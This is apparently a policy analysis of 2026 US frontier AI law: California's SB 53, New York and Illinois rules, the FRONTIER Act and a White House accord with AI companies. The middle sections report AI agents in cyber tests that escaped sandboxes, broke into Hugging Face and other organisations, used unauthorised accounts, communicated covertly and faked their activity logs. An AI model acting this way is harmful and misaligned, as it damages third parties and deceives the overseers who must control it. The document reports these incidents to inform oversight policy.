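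Some Illinois proposals would make such cases easier to win. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, testified in May for HB 5044, which would treat chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause. A family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a co-sponsor of SB 315, introduced a broader bill in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). It covers defective design and inadequate warnings, and would make a business that substantially changes an AI product liable as if it were the developer.

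OpenAI replied to the attorneys general that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Those protections may help it answer the claims about children, but they are a much weaker answer to the claims about delusions and medical advice, which can also harm adults. Even if OpenAI is ahead of other companies, that would not prove it had been careful enough.

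## California's disclosure law in practice, and the incidents of summer 2026

Illinois's audit law takes effect in 2027, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It is the first US frontier AI law whose use in practice can be examined. Its hardest test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and state officials concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

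### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law adopts parts of a report by a state working group of experts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they know the most about their own models, but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to check what the companies say.

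The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must also cover risks from models that only the company's staff use. If the company changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

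California, like Illinois, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the ways a model might cause such harm: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

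Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. Large developers must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority,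 such as the police, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can report incidents too.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also narrowed the list of incidents so that most count only if someone has actually been harmed, a change that became important in July.

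Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI supported it only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company lobbied against the bill. In a 2025 public letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned that large firms could absorb the costs of state rules but young companies often could not.

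New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and its definition of a critical safety incident is identical to California's, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, whereas California relies on an emergency agency with many other jobs. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

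### Promises that are hard to break

SB 53 specifies which subjects a large developer's framework must cover, but not what the developer must promise. The Assembly's analysis says the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) shows what a company may publish in response to the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by a model and loss of control. It defines capability tiers for judging these risks and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. These practices are sensible, and Anthropic had already been following much of the framework voluntarily.

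Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and may go beyond the law. In December 2025 it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later it openly loosened the voluntary policy, which shows that the law does little to protect promises made outside a compliance framework. A developer can limit its framework to promises it is sure of keeping and put more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

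The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one developer promises at least 30 days of biological risk testing for every new model, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both stop after 20 days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces, along with which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents.

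The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The model had reached the high-risk level, but the group found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

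OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune the possible violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

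A sentence in one model's safety report is a poor way to settle the meaning of a legally binding framework, particularly when the law provides a procedure for changing the framework and explaining why. This is true even though OpenAI may well have intended that meaning from the start. California could discourage such disputes by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. It would also have to require a minimum level of detail, because companies would otherwise respond by promising even less.

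### What the state can check

The Midas Project made its case by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. That method doesn't work when a company breaks a promise about its internal work. Before SB 53 took effect, ARI, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

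The summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services do not solve this problem, because the companies write them. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor or give the office regular access to models, logs or staff. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

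That is a damning remark from a senior lawmaker seven months after the law took effect, though it is not evidence that companies were breaking it. Verification, the second half of "trust but verify", had barely begun. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Few people have the necessary expertise, and they move between the government and the companies. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

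### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks and put the models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got out anyway. They worked out that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

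The models entered Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. In its first public account, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July.

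OpenAI told the victim and the public quickly once it understood what had happened. The bigger question is why it took so long to understand. Mission Local reports that the company noticed irregular activity by its agents as early as May. OpenAI later let outside researchers study how the models behaved, but they agreed not to examine how well the company investigated and handled the problem. Their report therefore cannot establish whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in.

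OpenAI's first description of the incident was also incomplete. On 28 July the company added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. In September, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. The agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

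Many people wanted OpenAI to release more information. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, but did so by choice.

### Anthropic looks through its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the check on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found that Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and other credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the organisation's data.

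Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. The models therefore had some reason to treat the systems they found as part of the exercise, and Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

The models' behaviour supports this only in part. In all four relevant runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

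| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in | About 11 July | April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| When the developer contacted the victims | By 21 July | 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one on 30 July |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's message, they might never have known that an outsider had got in or that they needed to fix the weaknesses the model had used. Anthropic had not noticed either until OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look, about three months after the earliest incident. One of the best arguments for compulsory reporting is that a report can lead other companies to find the same problem in their own systems.

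Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. On 9 September, Anthropic announced a fourth case of its own.

### Did any law require a report?

SB 53 was the only frontier AI law that could have applied, because the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

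The law's four kinds of critical safety incident closely resemble those in Anthropic's June framework, but the theft or alteration of model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, so three of the four require actual harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

That leaves a model's deception of its developer, which counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion may not have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore probably too simple in saying that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

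They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, since in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside researchers' report in late August, after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The hardest part to prove is still that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of it as an "unprecedented cyber incident" would help a prosecutor, but a court could still decide that stealing test answers is too different from killing 50 people to show such a risk.

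Anthropic's three incidents look even less likely to qualify. They caused no injuries, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment.

A report to the state might have achieved little anyway. Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, so OpenAI's voluntary posts gave California far more information than a compulsory report would have. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are also not public, and SB 53 does not require the developer to notify the victim. California does require companies to disclose certain data breaches, so a company hacked by an AI model might have to tell its customers even though the model's developer has no clear duty to tell the company.

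Other laws may still apply. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that its testing was responsible. That condition is important because if these tests stopped permanently, no one would know what attacks the next model could carry out.

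Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode added that the bill could have started setting up compulsory audits. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was less isolated than the company thought, although experts at Anthropic and Irregular missed a similar problem for months.

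Arnold and Llerena argue that the present test for reporting is backwards, because officials often need a detailed report to work out whether a model deceived its developer or showed a higher risk. They want the law to require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Under their proposal, an agency could update the list of reportable events and investigate serious cases. Less urgent reports could wait until the developer had dealt with the problem.

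Their list would need limits, since models often cheat on tests in minor ways and a small state office could receive more reports than it can handle. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer system is a clear threshold because it has an identifiable victim and nobody has to decide what a model intended.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI adopted a similar position over the summer. The incident rules in its June blueprint had covered only deployed models. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation.

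The Next Web reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. Under that definition, a developer might not have had to look for a case like the German website if the agents had taken nothing confidential.

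On 9 September OpenAI's Lehane proposed a further duty, to notify victims promptly of material access to protected systems, changes to them, or theft of confidential information. This would have helped the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, provided that Anthropic had noticed the break-ins. Lawmakers would need to define "prompt" and also require a report to the state, because a victim may prefer to keep quiet.

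Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, distrusted OpenAI's motives. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes would make competitors spend more on staff and monitoring, and that this cost could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. A year earlier, it had argued against state rules by citing the burden on smaller companies.

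The suspicion is reasonable for monitoring, which uses staff and computing power every day. It is much less reasonable for a duty to notify victims, which costs almost nothing unless a model breaks into a system. California could also limit the monitoring rule to large developers, as it already does with safety frameworks. Kimura, whose own company might gain from such a rule, accepts that it could be both useful for safety and convenient for OpenAI.

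Pranav Dixit of Business Insider saw another convenience for OpenAI, which could tell the world that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Calvin remembered how OpenAI had behaved when SB 53 was before the legislature, but he welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers, and that it helped to hear this from OpenAI.

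The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web doubted that lawmakers had time to act on it. OpenAI did not say whether it would follow the proposed rules voluntarily if lawmakers did not pass them.

### The four bills of September

On 9 September OpenAI also endorsed four other California bills. The legislature had already passed them, so the endorsement came too late to help them pass, but it may have made Newsom's decision easier. He signed all four by the end of the month.

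Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of OpenAI's endorsement. SB 813 creates a system for designating independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry must be ready by 1 January 2029, and from then on unregistered auditors may not carry out audits needed for compliance with state law.

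These laws address who is qualified to check a developer, but as the governor's office describes them, neither requires frontier developers to hire anyone. California will therefore have a register of approved auditors but not the yearly audit that Illinois requires from 2028. The obvious next step would be to add that audit to SB 53.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed both bills, saying they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The 2029 date gives California time to adopt those standards if they are ready by then.

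SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, protects children who use companion chatbots. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) explains in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. The law also requires risk assessments and independent audits. California does not require outside audits of models that can attack a power company.

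OpenAI's support for SB 1119 carries some weight, because the law applies directly to its product and could add to the claims against it. Google had asked Congress in June for several similar protections.

AB 1864 puts a much smaller burden on AI developers. It applies to companies that make synthetic DNA and to manufacturers of machines that produce it. They must verify their customers' identities and check what genetic material they send out, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. It fits Mark Zuckerberg's preference for controlling dangerous materials instead of access to models. It is also a useful safeguard whatever happens to AI regulation, since someone who gets instructions for a virus from a downloaded model still has to obtain the DNA.

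## The September 2026 accord and the bills in Congress

California could tighten its rules in September because it already had a frontier AI law to build on. Congress had not passed one, but by mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Before any frontier AI bill became law, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised to do voluntarily some of what the bills would have required.

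### A three-year freeze on state laws

On 4 June, two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) explains that the 269-page draft was meant to gather comments before anyone formally introduced a bill.

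The draft would have required federal audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

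A three-year freeze is less drastic than permanent preemption, but three years is a long time in this field. No developer had published a safety framework three years before the draft came out. New York's law and the first Illinois duties take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start in 2028. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the freeze could have covered all of those dates.

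GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as laws about development, so the freeze's reach would have depended on what counted as one. A rule that requires a safety framework clearly qualifies. A limit on how long children can use a chatbot is about a product, but a developer might argue that it had to train its model differently to comply.

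House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft suited OpenAI's strategy of replacing state rules with a national law, but it fit poorly with the framework Anthropic published six days later, which set strict conditions for displacing state laws.

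### The FRONTIER Act

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill in July. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It sorts their developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years, and a company must exceed the thresholds for both to count as large or very large.

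| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

Because the bill requires both figures, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a dangerous model but sold nothing would not count as large. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. Mark Zuckerberg has described a leading company that never releases its models as the most dangerous scenario, and the bill would require very little of such a company if it had no other income.

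For the companies it covers, the bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. For example, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas California sets none.

The yearly audit is much like the one in Illinois, but the bill explicitly gives auditors access to staff as well as records and systems. An auditor could therefore ask an engineer whether a promised pause had happened.

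The licensed organisations would do a technical assessment of whether a very large developer's safeguards and monitoring were good enough, including for models that only its employees used. They would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a finding softened before officials saw it, which might happen under Google's plan.

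An assessor would need to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a good way to deter evaluator shopping, because a lenient assessor would risk its business. It might also encourage assessors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and officials would then have to work out which ones mattered.

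The assessments would start within a year of the department licensing the first organisation with capacity to take on a client, and would never start if it never licensed one. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, so an administration that disliked the programme could slow it down without asking Congress.

The bill would also fix the main problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in California's law. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and losing control of a model or having its weights stolen would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, which sounds like loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase.

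A violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued, so a company that reported an incident 60 days late could owe up to $60 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue, which would help if federal officials were reluctant to enforce the law. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

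### A threshold that can only rise

The under secretary would have to consider how efficient training had become, but could only raise the bill's compute threshold, not lower it, and raising it would cover fewer models. This limit makes little sense when most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fall below the threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to cover models like these.

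The bill's definition of acceptable risk also needs improvement. Under it, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This gives the assessors a standard for judging the danger itself, which Illinois auditors lack.

But weighing a model's total expected benefits against its total expected harm can excuse carelessness. Let *V* be the value of the expected benefits, *P* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. The model passes if *V* is greater than *P* × *L*, but a court in a negligence case weighs each precaution separately.

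In the earlier example of the attack on power companies, a reasonable company would have made the $5 million fix because it would have removed an expected loss of $20 million. Under the bill's test, a model with $10 billion of expected benefits could pass without the fix, because $20 million is tiny by comparison. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable harm the test would allow. Lawmakers could solve this by also requiring any precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

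### The Senate talks and the coalition letter

Lawmakers became more willing to regulate AI in September, after Dario Amodei and other executives had warned about the speed of its progress. But McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that legislation might still take time, and PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

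The Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks on a bill. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. The sceptics feared the talks would let the industry police itself. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies.

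OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act the next day, so it was not simply looking for the weakest option. It could support both a demanding House bill and a looser Senate one because either might lead to the single national law it wanted. Anthropic tried to change the terms by circulating its own draft. That draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators because it let them certify themselves.

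On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The organisations included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, because it did not trust companies to write rules for their own products. It also asked for compulsory, independent audits, and for a federal law that would let states go further. It cited the summer's incidents and complaints from whistleblowers, and pointed out that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

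The June draft does not meet the last of these requests. The FRONTIER Act meets the request for audits and partly meets the one for standards. A federal official would set minimum requirements and license assessors, but developers would still choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks. The coalition did not explain what the government's standards should contain, which is the hardest part, but it was right that someone other than the developer should have the final say.

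### Campaign money

MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned political fund, got some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By comparison, California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of its frontier AI law.

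Brockman also backs Leading the Future, the fund that campaigns for federal law to override state rules. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The donations do not prove that anyone bought a policy. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 the year after the Brockmans gave their $25 million. Still, large donors usually get meetings more easily, and the groups behind the September letter were not represented at the White House two weeks later.

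### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January. Any bill not enacted by then expires, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Democratic leaders will then decide which bills reach a vote, and House Democrats had already rejected the June draft.

This makes a long freeze on state laws less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house. A law will probably need his support, so the voluntary arrangement he prefers is likely to influence what Congress can pass.

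### Four steps on one page

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though both made the Seoul promises in 2024.

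Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to take four steps:

1. It sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
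2. It gives an internal team the power to check that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. It designates an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and to oversee the response to problems.

The first step is broader than some of the companies' own proposals because it applies during training. Google tied its attestations to releases, and OpenAI's June rules on incidents applied only to deployed models, so neither would have covered the summer's break-ins.

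The board committee could be useful too. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors who heard directly from the safety team might have asked why nobody had acted. But they could stop a risky project only if the board had given them that authority, which the accord does not require.

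### What would the auditor check?

The accord's only standard for the controls is that they work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. xAI, for example, set itself a lenient limit for dishonesty when it tested Grok 4. An auditor who checked only whether xAI had applied that limit correctly would find nothing wrong.

An audit like this could still catch a failed control, such as the test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic wrongly believed were isolated. But the accord's wording would not let the auditor tell a company that a working control was too weak.

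The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit omits the main risks.

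Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her criticism is sound. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act answer part of it by barring financial interests between auditor and developer. She also says that neither technical evaluators nor conventional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. That is a good reason for the two to work together, since people who can test a model may not know how to check a company's records, and vice versa.

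The companies do not have to publish the results. The reports go to a committee of the board, so customers, insurers and the public may never learn that an auditor found a serious problem. A bad report also has no set consequence. The company does not have to delay a release, and nobody can fine it for ignoring the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that the companies would police each other because their businesses would be at risk if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Commercial pressure can work, but rivals and customers can't react to reports they haven't seen. A public promise may also have some legal force. If a company advertised its outside audits and then skipped them, a state attorney general might accuse it of misleading customers, as several already accuse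 OpenAI of doing over ChatGPT's safety.

### What the signatories had wanted

The companies had asked for very different things, and the accord gives some of them much more of what they wanted than others.

| Company | What it had asked for | What the accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory, published outside reviews and a power to block releases | Voluntary outside reviews, with no duty to publish them and no power to block |
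| OpenAI | Compulsory government tests, yearly audits and technical assessments | Outside assessments but no government test |
| Google | An industry-funded regulator and confidential audits | Audits that can stay confidential, but no regulator |
| Meta | No fixed review period, with independent directors approving safety criteria | No review period, a board committee and an outside auditor |
| xAI | A referee for the industry, in Musk's words | An auditor that each company chooses for itself |
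| Nvidia | No early restrictions on open-weight models | No restrictions on open-weight models |

Meta gave up the least of the four companies that had published detailed proposals. It had already offered a role for its independent directors, and the only new element was an outside auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI got the least of what they had asked for, but they lost little by signing because they could keep asking Congress for more. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

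Signing also required little change from the companies because they were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) noted. Anthropic already used outside reviewers. The accord could have more effect at xAI, which has been slower to accept outside checks. But it does not require system cards, and xAI could comply without telling the public any more than it does now.

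The accord is shorter than the commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023 and covers fewer subjects, but it brings in an outside auditor and makes directors responsible for the response. Neither document specifies who would do the auditing, and the companies are still free to choose.

### Is it a start or a substitute?

People who welcomed the accord disagreed about what should follow. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, treated the matter as settled. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United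 States would stick to self-regulation.

Amodei called the accord "a start". He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion", the Associated Press reported. His description was accurate, since the companies had agreed to hire auditors but not on what the auditors would check or what would happen next. Two months later he was still asking Congress to require testing and auditing.

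Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was wary of putting so much faith in self-policing. He pointed to the hacking incidents and expected such incidents to have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that left questions unanswered.

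Narayanan's argument is strongest for methods that are changing quickly, because a law that fixed today's tests in detail might soon be out of date. The argument is much weaker for basic duties, such as publishing an auditor's main findings or telling a victim about a break-in, because these do not depend on which test turns out to be best.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, before the meeting, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. The administration also had a political reason to act, because elections were five weeks away and voters were angry about data centres.

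### The task force

Trump first talked about a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. He then named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair. Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord therefore has an overseer, but one with no new legal power over the companies.

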